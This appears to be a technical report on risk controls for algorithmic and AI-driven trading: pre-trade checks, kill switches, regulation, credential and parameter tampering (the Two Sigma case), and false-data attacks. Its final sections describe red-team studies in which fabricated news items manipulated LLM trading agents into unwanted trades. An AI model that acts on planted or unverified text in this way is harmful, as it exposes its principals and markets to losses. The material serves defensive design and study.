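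The check must calculate correctly and use valid inputs. If the software uses a price of −1 to value a basket of shares, the basket will pass any positive cap, however many shares it contains. The check should therefore reject share orders when the price is missing, zero or negative. It also has to work with the systems around it. The PRA found that Citigroup tested its systems individually but never tested an order's flow through all of them. Testing the whole path with the price feed switched off might have revealed both the misleading value and the warning without a number.

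A gateway that only compares a few numbers is much easier to test than one that is also meant to assess whether a trade is wise. It will let unwise trades through, but the firm can be confident about what it blocks.

### Strategy, gateway, broker or venue

A firm can check an order inside the trading strategy, at the gateway through which its orders leave, at the broker or at the venue.

| Place | What it can count | What it can miss |
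|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Its own orders and their purpose | Other strategies' orders, and its own faults |
| Firm's gateway | All orders that leave through it | Orders sent by another route |
| Broker | All the customer's orders through that broker | Orders through other brokers |
| Venue | All orders at that venue | Positions and orders elsewhere |

The strategy has the most information about an order's purpose, so it can check the order against that purpose. But if a fault corrupts the strategy's count of filled shares, a check that uses the same count will also be wrong. A gateway runs separately from the strategies and can add up the orders from all of the firm's strategies. Many of the ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review check orders at an internal server, which blocks any order that breaches a limit.

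Several respondents to the SEC wanted venues to do more of the checking. A venue treats every order alike and is the last to receive it, so nobody who trades there can avoid its check. But it cannot monitor a customer's activity elsewhere, so it cannot enforce a limit on the customer's total exposure. The SEC welcomed checks by venues but left the main responsibility with brokers.

A check at the venue can also do harm if the firm isn't ready for a rejection. In May 2018, a client of Citigroup wanted to transfer 3,516,027 shares by buying and selling the same number at the closing price. According to the PRA, the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent 2,000,000 shares back to the closing auction with no price limit. They did not notice the rejected sale until after the auction.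 The purchase pushed up the closing price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The exchange had applied its rule correctly, but Citigroup's system did not check orders against exchange limits before sending them, and its monitoring tool did not link the purchase to the sale.

Checking an order in several places takes longer. Four checks of 50 microseconds each add a fifth of a millisecond, which makes no difference to a pension fund but may make a high-frequency firm miss the trade. The checks may also give different results. If the gateway has recorded a cancellation and the broker has not, the broker may reject an order that the gateway just approved. Old prices can also cause a check to reject a sensible order. If a share has fallen from $50 to $46 and the check still uses $50, a limit of 5% either way will reject a sale at $46.

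Duplicated checks are worth the delay when they can fail independently, for instance because they use different price feeds. For most firms, the gateway should apply the full set of limits, the broker should apply its own cap based on its own records, and the venue should refuse only orders that look plainly wrong for its market.

### What the law requires

In the United States, brokers must follow the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still listed it in July 2026. The rule covers securities but not ordinary futures contracts. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) confirms that the rule applies to every order, whether entered by hand or generated by a computer. An order from a trading agent therefore needs the same checks as any other.

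The rule requires the broker with market access to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". Before 2010, some brokers let customers connect to exchanges under the broker's name and relied on the customers' own checks. The SEC objected that such a customer "would be policing itself" while the broker bore the immediate financial risk. A broker may now use software from an outside supplier or an exchange, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The SEC staff judge independence by the substance of the relationship, so a supplier with close business ties to the customer may not count as independent even if the two have different owners.

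The one exception to exclusive control is that a broker may pass certain regulatory checks, such as whether the final customer may trade a particular share, to another registered broker that knows the customer better. The two need a written contract, and the broker with market access remains responsible and keeps control of the financial limits. The SEC also exempted brokers that only forward orders from one exchange to another with a better price, because those orders have just passed a full check. These brokers must still screen for erroneous and duplicate orders.

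Article 15 of the European Commission's Regulation 2017/589, "Pre-trade controls on order entry", sets out the European Union's requirements. Investment firms must apply price limits, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on messages, and must count every order against these limits as soon as they send it. If a firm wants to submit an order that its controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The regulation differs in scope from the American rule because it applies to firms engaged in algorithmic trading, in which a computer determines features of an order such as its timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. Separate chapters cover firms that give clients direct electronic access to a venue and firms that clear trades for others.

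Britain kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 provides for its revocation, but an official copy of the regulation from May 2024 listed the revocation as not yet made, and the FCA was still assessing firms against the regulation in August 2025. All ten firms in that review had adequate pre-trade controls, though some had not clearly documented who was responsible for them. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator used attestations (formal confirmations from a firm) with two of the firms to make sure they made progress.

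Australia's regulator, ASIC, sets out its expectations in Regulatory Guide 241, *Electronic trading*, which covers the automated filters that market participants apply to orders before they reach the market.

### Proving that an order complies

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a more ambitious check for trading agents built on language models. An agent's order would be released only after a computer had verified a mathematical proof that the order complies with the firm's rules. The proof would be written in Lean 4, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks proofs.

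A compliance officer writes the rules in English. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates them into Lean. When the agent proposes an order, other software collects its details and current facts, such as the capital available, and states as a conjecture that the order satisfies every rule. If Lean's kernel verifies the conjecture, the order goes out. Otherwise, the software blocks it and records why.

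An alternative is to have a second language model review the first one's orders. Rashie argues that such a filter might block 99.9% of forbidden trades but could never be guaranteed to block them all. At that rate, a faulty program that sent a million forbidden orders would get about 1,000 of them through. Rashie also says each call to the second model adds half a second or more, and an agent that sends 20 orders a second would send at least ten more during that time. These are strong reasons not to use a language model to enforce numerical limits, since comparing two numbers requires no judgement.

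Rashie's legal argument, that a filter fails the Market Access Rule's test of exclusive control if it might miss a bad order, is weaker. The SEC uses "exclusive control" to refer to who operates and adjusts the controls, and it requires them to be "reasonably designed", not infallible. A language model could still fail the test if its supplier can change it without the broker's agreement.

The proposal's speed claims also need some caution. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for deciding who may access a computer system. Those tests measured how quickly a Lean model evaluates an access request, which is a different task from proving that a trade complies. Rashie reports no speed test of the proposed trading system.

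A proof covers only the rule as written in Lean and the numbers supplied to it. One of Rashie's sample rules is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." With $500 million of capital, this could limit each trade to $50 million, or limit the day's trades to $50 million in total. Under the first reading, an agent could make ten trades of $30 million and spend $300 million. Both versions are valid Lean, and the kernel cannot check which one the compliance officer meant. Rashie identifies translation as the main vulnerability, since an attacker might get a forbidden action translated as a permitted one. Rashie proposes a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols, and a trial period in which compliance staff compare the system's decisions with their own before it can block anything.

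The numbers can be wrong even if the rule is right. Citigroup's system displayed a basket value of −$58 million, and a kernel would readily verify that

−$58 million ≤ $100 million

Proving that an order fits under a limit also does not reserve capacity for it. If two $30 million orders arrive together and the software supplies an exposure of zero for both, the kernel can correctly verify that each fits under a $50 million cap, although together they exceed it. Using Lean does not reduce the firm's need for atomic reservation. Rashie's claim that firms could become "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" is therefore much too strong, particularly because an order can be within every numerical limit and still be part of an unlawful scheme.

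For a single numerical limit, an ordinary comparison in code is just as predictable as a proof. Formal verification is more useful when a firm applies it to the checking program. The argument that F + R can never exceed C covers every possible sequence of orders, so a firm could verify it in Lean once, before the program goes live, and would not need a proof for each order. Amazon similarly uses Lean to prove that in Cedar, a rule forbidding an action always overrides a rule permitting it. A trading firm with hundreds of overlapping limits could use the same method to make sure that no permission overrides a prohibition.

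## Stopping a system that is going wrong

An order check deals with one order at a time. If a program has a fault that its limits don't cover, or if nobody yet knows what is wrong with it, the firm needs to stop it altogether. Firms usually do this with a *kill switch*, which cancels the program's open orders and blocks new ones.

### The steps of a stop

A complete stop has five steps:

1. Block new orders.
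2. Cancel open orders.
3. Confirm each cancellation.
4. Reconcile positions, which means comparing the firm's own records with those of its venues and brokers.
5. Decide what to do with the positions the firm still holds.

Blocking new orders comes before cancelling existing ones because a program will often replace orders that disappear. If it is set to keep 200 orders in the market, cancelling all 200 makes it send 200 more. The block should sit outside the program, for example at the gateway, since a faulty program may not respond to an instruction to stop.

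Official definitions differ on these first two steps. The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading defines "kill functionality" only as the ability to cancel unexecuted orders immediately, and deals with shutting down the algorithm in a separate article. A firm could therefore meet this definition by cancelling its orders and still continue trading. The PRA (2018) expects firms to have controls that stop trading or prevent a user's access, and that keep trading stopped until a person restarts it.

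A cancellation request can arrive too late or go unanswered. Suppose a firm asks to cancel 200 orders. The venues confirm 188 cancellations, report that nine orders filled before the request arrived, and don't respond about the other three. The firm has to treat those three as open until it learns otherwise. FIA recommends that exchanges give firms a way to view and cancel their orders without relying on the connection the program was using. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to cancel a member's orders on request when the member is technically unable to do so.

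The nine late fills have changed the firm's position, and its own records may be the part of the system that failed. The firm therefore needs outside records for the fourth step. The European Commission requires firms to reconcile their records with information from venues and brokers in real time wherever that information is supplied in real time.

### What a stop leaves behind

After a trading program stops, its positions keep gaining or losing value, much as a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat for some time after it shuts down. Bloomfield and Wetherilt, who compare trading with nuclear power, note that bringing a reactor to a stable state can be quite complex.

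Suppose a firm's program is set to buy $60 million of shares and sell $60 million of index futures, so that a general fall in the market will cost the firm little. The kill switch trips when the program has bought all the shares but sold only $20 million of futures. The firm now has $40 million of unhedged shares and would lose $800,000 if the market fell 2%. Another minute of trading might have reduced that risk almost to zero.

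According to FIA, some kill switches block orders that increase risk but still allow orders that reduce it. The simplest test for one instrument is

|p + q| < |p|

where p is the current position and q is the order, with sales counted as negative. A program that holds 100,000 shares may sell 60,000, which leaves 40,000, but it may not sell 250,000, which would leave it short by 150,000. Like an exposure cap, the test must also count open orders.

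This test gives the wrong result for the unfinished hedge. Selling another $40 million of futures would enlarge the futures position, so the switch would block the one trade that removes most of the risk. Someone has to complete the hedge by another route.

After a shutdown, both selling the remaining positions and holding them can be expensive. If selling $40 million of shares at once lowers the average price by 1%, the firm loses $400,000. Waiting a day might avoid most of that loss, but if the market often moves by 2% in a day, the firm could easily lose $800,000. Staff are unlikely to compare these options well during an emergency, so the firm should choose in advance and name someone to carry out the decision. The European Commission requires firms to have alternative arrangements for managing leftover orders and positions, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly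 trading. The PRA also asks firms to plan for the contracts they might break if trading stops, such as a promise to complete a customer's order.

### Reaction time

While a firm reacts to a fault, the program keeps trading:

added exposure = rate of trading × (detection time + decision time + action time)

Knight Capital built up unwanted positions at an average pace of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop that took two seconds in total would have let through about $4.9 million of them, and a human response that took ten minutes about $1.48 billion. If Knight had lost the same 7% of its positions in each case, the loss would have been around $340,000 with the automatic stop and just over $100 million with the human response.

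Suppose the ten minutes consist of three minutes to notice the problem, six to agree on a response and one to disconnect the system. A standing rule that whoever sees unexplained positions must disconnect the system before investigating could remove most of the six minutes, which amount to about $890 million at Knight's pace. A faster switch could save at most the final minute. The European Commission allows alerts to arrive up to five seconds after an event, which amounts to about $12 million at the same pace.

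If the stop trips when exposure reaches a threshold, the detection time is the threshold divided by the rate of trading. The formula then becomes

exposure at the stop = threshold + rate of trading × (decision time + action time)

so the firm can work backwards from the exposure it could tolerate:

highest safe threshold = tolerable exposure − rate of trading × (decision time + action time)

Suppose a program can trade $20 million a second and the firm can tolerate $50 million. If the program takes two seconds to stop after reaching the alarm threshold, it could trade another $40 million, so the threshold can be no higher than $10 million. If a person takes ten minutes to respond, the program could trade another $12 billion, and no threshold would be low enough. The firm would have to automate the stop or slow the program to less than about $83,000 a second.

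The formula assumes a steady rate. If a fault spreads, as Knight's did, an average rate will underestimate the cost of the last few minutes.

### The comparison with nuclear protection

A reactor has control systems that keep it running efficiently and separate protection systems that shut it down. Bloomfield and Wetherilt explain that a protection system is simple in outline. It measures quantities such as temperature and pressure, compares them with fixed limits, and drops rods into the core to stop the reaction if any quantity reaches its limit. It can override every other system in the plant. The limits are well short of the point of damage to allow for measurement errors, and the plant normally operates well inside them. The $10 million threshold leaves a similar margin below the $50 million the firm could tolerate.

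For a trading firm, the strategy corresponds to the control system and the kill switch to the protection system. If both run on the same server, a crash that leaves orders in the market can disable the switch as well.

Nuclear engineers use two figures to specify how reliable a protection system must be. The first, the *probability of failure on demand*, is the chance that the system fails when the plant needs it. The second is the rate of false trips, which are shutdowns when nothing dangerous has happened. Both are needed because a system that shut the plant down far too often could still have a low probability of failure on demand.

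If a trading program needs an emergency stop twice a year, and the kill switch has a 0.01 probability of failing each time, then

2 × 0.01 = 0.02 unprotected events a year

or one in 50 years on average. The average can be misleading, since there is still about an 18% chance of at least one such event in the first ten years. Bloomfield and Wetherilt report that Britain has required its primary reactor protection systems to fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands. With two demands a year, this would mean one unprotected event in 500 to 5,000 years. They consider these requirements modest beside those claimed for some aviation and defence systems. Their example of a limit on false trips is one every ten years.

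FIA suggests that a kill switch may ultimately be redundant if the trader, broker and exchange all have adequate pre-trade controls. The same calculation helps to assess this claim. Suppose these controls reduce the demands on the switch from two a year to one every five years. The same switch then leaves one unprotected event every 500 years instead of every 50. The firm would need the switch less often, but without it would have an unprotected event every five years.

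#### Showing that the switch is reliable enough

A firm that claims a failure probability of 0.01 needs 299 independent tests without a failure to rule out a higher probability with 95% confidence. The arithmetic is the same as for faults in simulated trading days. At one test a year, this would take about three centuries. Real emergencies are too rare to add much evidence. According to Bloomfield and Wetherilt, computerised protection systems in French reactors had probably responded to only about 500 trips after many years of use.

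The nuclear industry tests its emergency shutdown systems by simulating demands on them many thousands of times. A trading firm could test its stop button the same way over a weekend, by repeatedly making a test program misbehave and checking each time that all its orders are cancelled. This would measure the reliability of the software and connections, but it would reveal little about whether a person would press the button.

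Reactor designers reduce both kinds of error by using several measuring channels and a vote. Typically, any two channels out of four can shut the plant down. Suppose a trading firm has three monitors, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day. If any one of them can stop trading, the firm will have seven or eight false stops a year. If two must agree, and their errors are independent, it will have about one every 13 years.

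Independence is hard to achieve. Bloomfield and Wetherilt cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task, and adding a second program made failure only 10 to 100 times less likely on average. One explanation is that some cases are inherently difficult, so separate teams make similar mistakes on them. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together once in a million if they were independent, but the experiments suggest that once in 10,000 to 100,000 is more realistic. Three monitors that all take their prices from one supplier would fail together more often.

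#### Targets in finance

In 2012 Bloomfield and Wetherilt found that finance had no formal way of stating how reliable its risk controls needed to be, and had set no numerical targets for the risk of a market crash. Their review mainly covered controls on whole markets, but the rules for individual firms have a similar gap. The PRA expects a firm to check periodically whether its kill switch works and how quickly, but sets no maximum for the probability of failure or the rate of false trips. The European Commission sets the five-second limit on alerts, but its articles on kill functionality and business continuity contain no reliability figure either.

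A reasonable argument against copying the nuclear approach is that a reactor is a fixed machine whose physics engineers understand, whereas a market is only partly observable and the programs in it change quickly. An estimate of two demands a year could be out of date within months. It is therefore hard to set a target for how often accidents happen, but much easier to set one for the switch. Whether a command blocks every new order and cancels every open one depends on ordinary software and connections, and the firm can measure it.

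### Choosing what triggers a stop

| Trigger | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss since a set time | A strategy that keeps losing money | The firm has already lost the money |
| Message rate | A loop that sends or cancels orders too fast | A busy market also raises the rate |
| Position mismatch | Missing, duplicated or unrecorded trades | Late reports look like mismatches |
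| Lost connection | A program that staff can no longer control | Cancellation may leave a hedge unfinished |
| Model confidence | Situations unfamiliar to the model | Confident mistakes pass |

A loss trigger can act too late when a program trades on a large scale. Heavy buying pushes up the price, so the shares the program has already bought may show a profit at the latest price. The loss appears only when the buying stops, and by then the firm owns far too many shares.

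A position mismatch is a much better trigger for stopping a fault like Knight's, where the router kept trading after the customers' orders had been filled. To avoid halting for every late report, a firm might stop trading only if a mismatch exceeds $1 million and lasts more than a second.

Exchanges offer a service called *cancel-on-disconnect*, which tries to cancel all orders from a trading session when its connection fails. FIA describes it as a "best-effort attempt" and wants it to be optional, because cancelling can add to a firm's risk. The service also may not cover a customer who trades through a broker's systems. If only the customer's link to the broker fails, the broker is still connected to the exchange, so the customer will typically have to ask the broker to cancel the orders manually.

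A newer idea for systems that learn is the confidence trigger. Aldridge and Krawciw propose a kill switch based on signals from inside the model instead of the confidence it reports, because a language model can produce the words "95% sure" whether or not anything in its calculations supports them. One internal signal might be how widely the model spreads probability over the possible answers. This could be a useful extra trigger, but a model can be wrong even when it puts most of the probability on one answer, and a firm that rents its model from a supplier may not have access to such signals.

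European law requires a trading system to be disabled automatically after a strategy has made a set number of repeated executions, and to stay disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

### Automatic or manual, partial or full

The PRA expects firms to have both manual and automatic stops. FIA describes activating a kill switch as a qualitative decision and a last resort, which fits manual stops better than automatic ones.

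The reaction-time formula is a sensible way to decide which programs a person can stop and which need an automatic stop. If a program trades $100,000 a minute, a person who takes ten minutes to stop it lets it trade $1 million, which a large firm can probably accept. A program that trades that amount in a fraction of a second needs an automatic stop. People are still better at recognising trouble that no trigger covers, such as wrong prices that a data supplier reports by telephone.

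At the Sizewell B reactor in England, nobody needs to intervene for the first 30 minutes after the automatic protection system activates, according to Bloomfield and Wetherilt. After that, the plan relies on operators and other experts, because people are better at diagnosing an unexpected problem and planning the recovery. A trading firm could likewise automate the block and the cancellations, then let people decide what to do with the positions. Thirty minutes would usually be too long to leave a large position unhedged, so the firm might also need to automate some basic hedging.

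A stop can cover a single program or the whole firm. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a manual page from a supplier of trading software, describes a screen that cancels orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and can cancel only buy orders or only sell orders. The European Commission requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order, so that a partial stop is possible.

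A partial stop does less damage to healthy strategies, but someone first has to find the faulty one. Suppose a firm runs ten strategies, each earning $2,000 a minute, and one goes wrong. Stopping all ten for ten minutes costs $180,000 in lost earnings from the nine healthy strategies. Searching for the faulty one for five minutes while everything keeps running would add about $740 million of positions at Knight's pace. When staff can't identify the source within seconds, they should usually stop everything and then restore each strategy as they clear it. Searching first can be better when the fault is slow and the firm has many unfinished hedges.

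### The legal duty and the right to stop

In the European Union, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must have kill functionality that covers all its venues and all its traders, desks and clients. A firm that gives clients direct electronic access must also be able to stop their order flow. The duty still applies in Britain, where a note by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys on the FCA's 2025 review lists it among firms' obligations. The PRA's expectations also cover algorithmic trading that other rules leave out, such as spot foreign exchange.

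Several people should be able to stop a program. FIA says both the trader and the person responsible for risk can operate the switch. The European Commission requires compliance staff to have direct access to the switch or constant contact with someone who has access. Parties outside the firm can also stop the program. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), written for its BrokerTec venues, allows the customer, the venue, the clearing house (which guarantees completed trades) or a regulator to initiate a stop.

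Because so many people can act, the firm needs a rule for disagreements. FIA recommends that a trader not be able to override a stop imposed by the broker. Similarly, if a firm's risk manager stops a program, the trader who runs it shouldn't be able to restart it alone.

### Restarting

A firm can safely require more approval to restart a program than to stop it, because a stopped program can't build up new positions while people decide. The firm might let one person stop a program but require two to restart it, including someone whose pay doesn't depend on the program's profits. The PRA expects the written procedure to name the people with authority to restart the program and list the factors they should consider.

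The checks before a restart should at least cover whether staff have found the cause, whether every old order is closed, and whether the program's recorded positions match outside records. If a program's target is 100,000 shares and its record still shows zero after the firm has bought them, it will buy them all again when it restarts.

Staff should also delete any orders that built up during the stop. A program that kept producing one order every five seconds for 20 minutes will have 240 in the queue, all based on old prices. After a restart, the system should at first run under the same low limits as newly released software.

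A restart shouldn't reset a loss limit without approval. A program with a $1 million limit can lose $5 million in a day if staff restart it four times and each restart sets the loss count back to zero.

### Rehearsal

The European Commission requires firms to test their business continuity arrangements every year, including their policy for using the kill switch. Firms must also test periodically whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, even outside trading hours. The PRA wants the assessment of the switch to include its speed, so a rehearsal should measure the time from the first sign of trouble to the last confirmed cancellation.

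Testing a kill switch when few orders are open can make it appear faster than it is. If a firm has 40,000 open orders and its connection carries 1,000 messages a second, cancelling them one by one takes 40 seconds, but a test with 50 orders would finish almost instantly. If the exchange offers a single command that cancels every order, using it would avoid the delay.

The rehearsal should also include a failure of the firm's own network. FIA warns that this may also disable the backup channels for managing orders, which leaves cancel-on-disconnect as the only automatic way to remove them. If the firm has turned that service off to protect its hedges, staff will need a telephone number for the exchange or the broker, and a list of open orders they can read without the network.

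## Protecting delegated authority against misuse and attack

A faulty program usually trades in a way that someone eventually notices, but a person who misuses a program can choose trades that stay within its limits and set off no alarms. The harm they can do depends mainly on which part of the system they control.

| What the adversary controls | Harm | Property that fails | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
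| Credentials | Orders the principal never authorised | Authenticity of the sender | Credentials are narrow and expire soon |
| Code | Orders with no working limits | Integrity of the program | Servers run only signed releases |
| Parameters | Trades outside the intended strategy | Integrity of the settings | A second person approves changes, and a separate program compares live values with approved ones |
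| Input data | Permitted trades made for false reasons | Accuracy and authenticity of the data | The program uses independent sources and rejects implausible or old data |
| Instructions an agent reads | Trades that serve an outsider's purpose | Separation of instructions from data | Keys and limits stay outside the model's reach |

The attacker may be an outsider or an employee, and can use one kind of control to gain another. For example, a thief with an administrator's password can then change the code.

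### Stolen credentials

A program identifies itself to a broker with a credential, usually a secret key. If a thief copies the key, the broker can't tell the thief's orders from the program's. Denying the key permission to withdraw money is a sensible precaution, but a thief could still take money by making the account buy an obscure asset at an inflated price from an accomplice.

A narrow credential permits only what the task needs. For the pension fund's sale of 100,000 shares, it could allow only orders to sell that company's shares, sent from the firm's own gateway before the market closes. A thief could still sell the fund's shares badly but could not buy anything. If the broker's keys can't carry such restrictions, the firm can keep the broker's key at its gateway and give the program a narrower credential that works only there.

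Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage from theft. A thief who copies a credential at a random moment can use it for half its life on average, which is six months for a key that lasts a year and seven and a half minutes for one that lasts 15 minutes. A program that trades $20 million a second could still send $9 billion of orders in seven and a half minutes, so the firm also needs an exposure cap. Expiry doesn't cancel orders the thief has already placed, and someone who controls the program's server can keep requesting new credentials until the firm withdraws the program's right to request them.

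Article 18 of the European regulation on algorithmic trading requires investment firms to protect the "confidentiality, integrity, authenticity, and availability of data" and to manage identities and access effectively. Firms must be able to identify everyone with critical access to their systems, and they must limit the number of such people and monitor what they do. Each year they must simulate cyber-attacks through penetration tests and vulnerability scans. After a material breach, they must promptly tell the regulator, then report what happened and what they have done to prevent a repeat.

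The requirement to identify people with critical access does not expressly mention programs. Misuse of a program's credential can do as much damage as misuse of a person's, so a firm should also list the programs that have critical access and name a person responsible for each. The article applies only to investment firms, so it imposes no such duties on a customer who connects an agent to a personal brokerage account.

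### Altered code

An attacker who changes a trading program can remove the limits inside it. Changing the gateway is worse, because its limits apply to every program that trades through it. Comparing version numbers would have caught Knight Capital's outdated server, but an attacker can copy a version number.

Firms can identify the reviewed version of a trading program by its cryptographic *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from the whole contents of a file. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and for a well-designed hash nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. After reviewing the code, an authorised person signs the fingerprint with a private key. Each server refuses to run a program without a valid signature. The developer should not have the signing key, or the signature will prove only that the developer approved their own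 work.

A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the code is harmless, since the reviewer may have missed something. It also can't cover code written after the release. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and audited the seven whose code was public. Two of the seven had a language model write code and then ran it on the host computer without isolation. Since nobody can sign such code in advance, a firm should run it only in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no trading keys and no connection to the market.

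### Changed parameters at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, trades for clients using computer models that forecast prices. In January 2025 the SEC issued a settled order against the firm over a weakness in how it protected these models. Modellers and other staff could write directly to a database that held parameters of live models, so they could change how an approved model behaved.

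According to the order, Two Sigma employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, without admitting or denying the findings, and had already repaid affected clients $165 million.

The SEC later sued the former employee, Jian Wu, alleging that he secretly altered at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023 (SEC, *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). According to the SEC, he claimed that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Two Sigma had known of the weakness for about 32 months when the alleged changes began.

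Prosecutors allege that he acted to increase his pay. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts his inflated year-end compensation at about $23 million. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and no court had tested the allegations.

Copied forecasts can harm clients even if the original forecast is good. Suppose a firm puts $50 million behind each of two models because it believes they are independent. If the second is secretly a copy of the first, the firm has $100 million depending on one forecast. A 5% loss then costs $5 million instead of $2.5 million, even though every order may be for a permitted share, at a sensible price and of an ordinary size. The SEC says the changes at Two Sigma altered the amounts, concentrations and frequencies of trades.

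#### Separating the duties

Clark and Wilson's rule that different people should authorise different steps applies directly here. A modeller may propose a new value, but someone else must approve it, and only a deployment program can write it to the live database. The modeller's account has no write access, because otherwise the approval procedure would depend entirely on the modeller's willingness to follow it.

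The approver also needs independent evidence. Prosecutors allege that Wu tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. A second person who saw only those results could have approved the models in good faith. Someone other than the modeller should therefore choose the test data and run the final test.

#### Signing and logging each change

The person who approves a change can sign the exact parameter values, and the deployment program can reject any values that lack a valid signature. The European Commission already requires firms to record the time, author and approver of material changes. The log should also show the old and new values.

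The log needs protection too. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that when Two Sigma uncovered the scheme, Wu made more unauthorised changes to hide the earlier ones. If each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. But an insider who can write to the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the firm should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that the modellers can't change.

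#### Comparing live and approved values

A separate program can read the parameters that each model is using and check that

hash(live parameters) = hash(approved parameters)

A program compares the model's values with an approved copy and, if they differ, stops the model or cuts its limits until someone explains the difference. If the comparison runs hourly, an unauthorised change would last about an hour at most, compared with the 21 months of alleged tampering at Two Sigma. The comparison must cover the values in the model's memory as well as those in the database, since the two may differ. An insider who can change these values must not be able to alter the approved copy.

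Some models recalculate their parameters every day, so a check that requires an exact match with approved values would fail each morning. The firm could instead approve the recalculation procedure and a range for each parameter, measured from the last value that a person approved. If the range were measured from the previous day's value, an insider could move a parameter a long way through small daily changes.

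The firm should also monitor the models' forecasts. Jonathan Stempel reported for Reuters that the scheme began to unravel when employees noticed higher correlations than expected between Wu's models and others. Checking correlations is slower than comparing parameters because it takes enough forecasts to reveal a pattern. But it can also expose a model that someone approved by mistake, which comparing parameters would miss because the live and approved parameters would match.

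### False data

On 23 April 2013, a hacking group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). Prices recovered within minutes after the Associated Press and the White House denied the report.

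We cannot tell from the size of the fall how much of the selling came from programs that read news, programs that followed falling prices, or people. No one had to break into a trading firm to cause the fall, because the firms had chosen to act on public information. Checks on market prices would not have detected the false report, since prices really were falling.

#### Several sources

For prices, a program can take the median of several feeds. If three feeds report $49.98, $50.01 and $5.00, their average is about $35 but their median is $49.98. With *n* feeds, the median stays within the range of the honest ones as long as the number of false feeds *f* satisfies

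f < n ÷ 2

Three feeds can tolerate one false price, and five can tolerate two. If all of them get their prices from the same supplier, they provide no more protection than one.

News is harder to corroborate because outlets repeat each other. In 2013, a program could have checked the hackers' tweet against the Associated Press's own news service, which the hackers did not need to control to post it. But a firm that profits from being first may lose the trade while it waits for confirmation. As a compromise, the firm could let unconfirmed news cancel the program's waiting orders but not start new trades. An attacker could still interrupt the program's trading, but could not make it sell at the lowest price.

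#### Plausibility bounds and stale data

A plausibility bound rejects a value that is too far from the data the program already has. A bound of 10%, for example, rejects a share price that suddenly moves from $50 to $5. It can also reject a genuine collapse, so after a rejection the program should pause and alert someone rather than keep trading on the last accepted price. As with a price floor, a bound that follows the latest price can drift, so the program also needs a limit on the total move over a longer period.

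An attacker who can't falsify data may still be able to delay it or send old data again. To prevent this, the program refuses any message for which

current time − time of message > maximum age

Suppose a share falls from $50 to $46 while the program's data feed still shows $50. If the program bids up to $50 a share for 100,000 shares, it could overpay by as much as $400,000. The data supplier should set and sign the time on each message, because otherwise an attacker could put a new time on an old price. Numbering the messages also lets the program reject repeats.

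A maximum age for prices can be too strict for thinly traded shares, which may go several minutes without a trade and so without a new price. The supplier can send a regular signal to confirm that the feed is working, so the program can tell whether an old price is still current or the connection has broken.

#### False news and trading agents

Wang and Saxena tested how easily false news can influence a trading agent. Their attacker could post public text but had no access to the agent's instructions, code or account. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to decide whether to buy, sell or hold each of 15 American stocks. The researchers wrote 62 false items about events such as company announcements and legal trouble, and ran about 10,000 trading decisions. An attack succeeded if it changed the agent's choice of action or number of shares.

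Fabricated news succeeded 62% of the time on average, and two items of about 30 words each succeeded on all 15 stocks. When the researchers removed signs of credibility, such as a named source, but kept the claim the same, the success rate of some items fell from 100% to 0%. This drop also makes random variation in the model an unlikely explanation for the results. On average, an attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power.

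The 62% figure counts any change in the trade, so it does not measure how often an attacker could obtain a particular trade. It also averages over very different situations. A fake display of technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had been about to hold, but only 12% when it had been about to buy. A defence that works when the agent is about to buy may therefore fail when it is about to hold.

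Larger models were less vulnerable to some attacks. With GPT-4o, the success rate of several types fell to zero, but fabricated facts still succeeded 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better against them. In their review of published designs, Wang and Saxena also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each sold its entire position after a single fake headline, and did the same after reading the fake press release that had cost Emulex, an American technology company, $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes in 2000. None of the 15 designs they reviewed both checks the origin of a news item and compares it with other sources.

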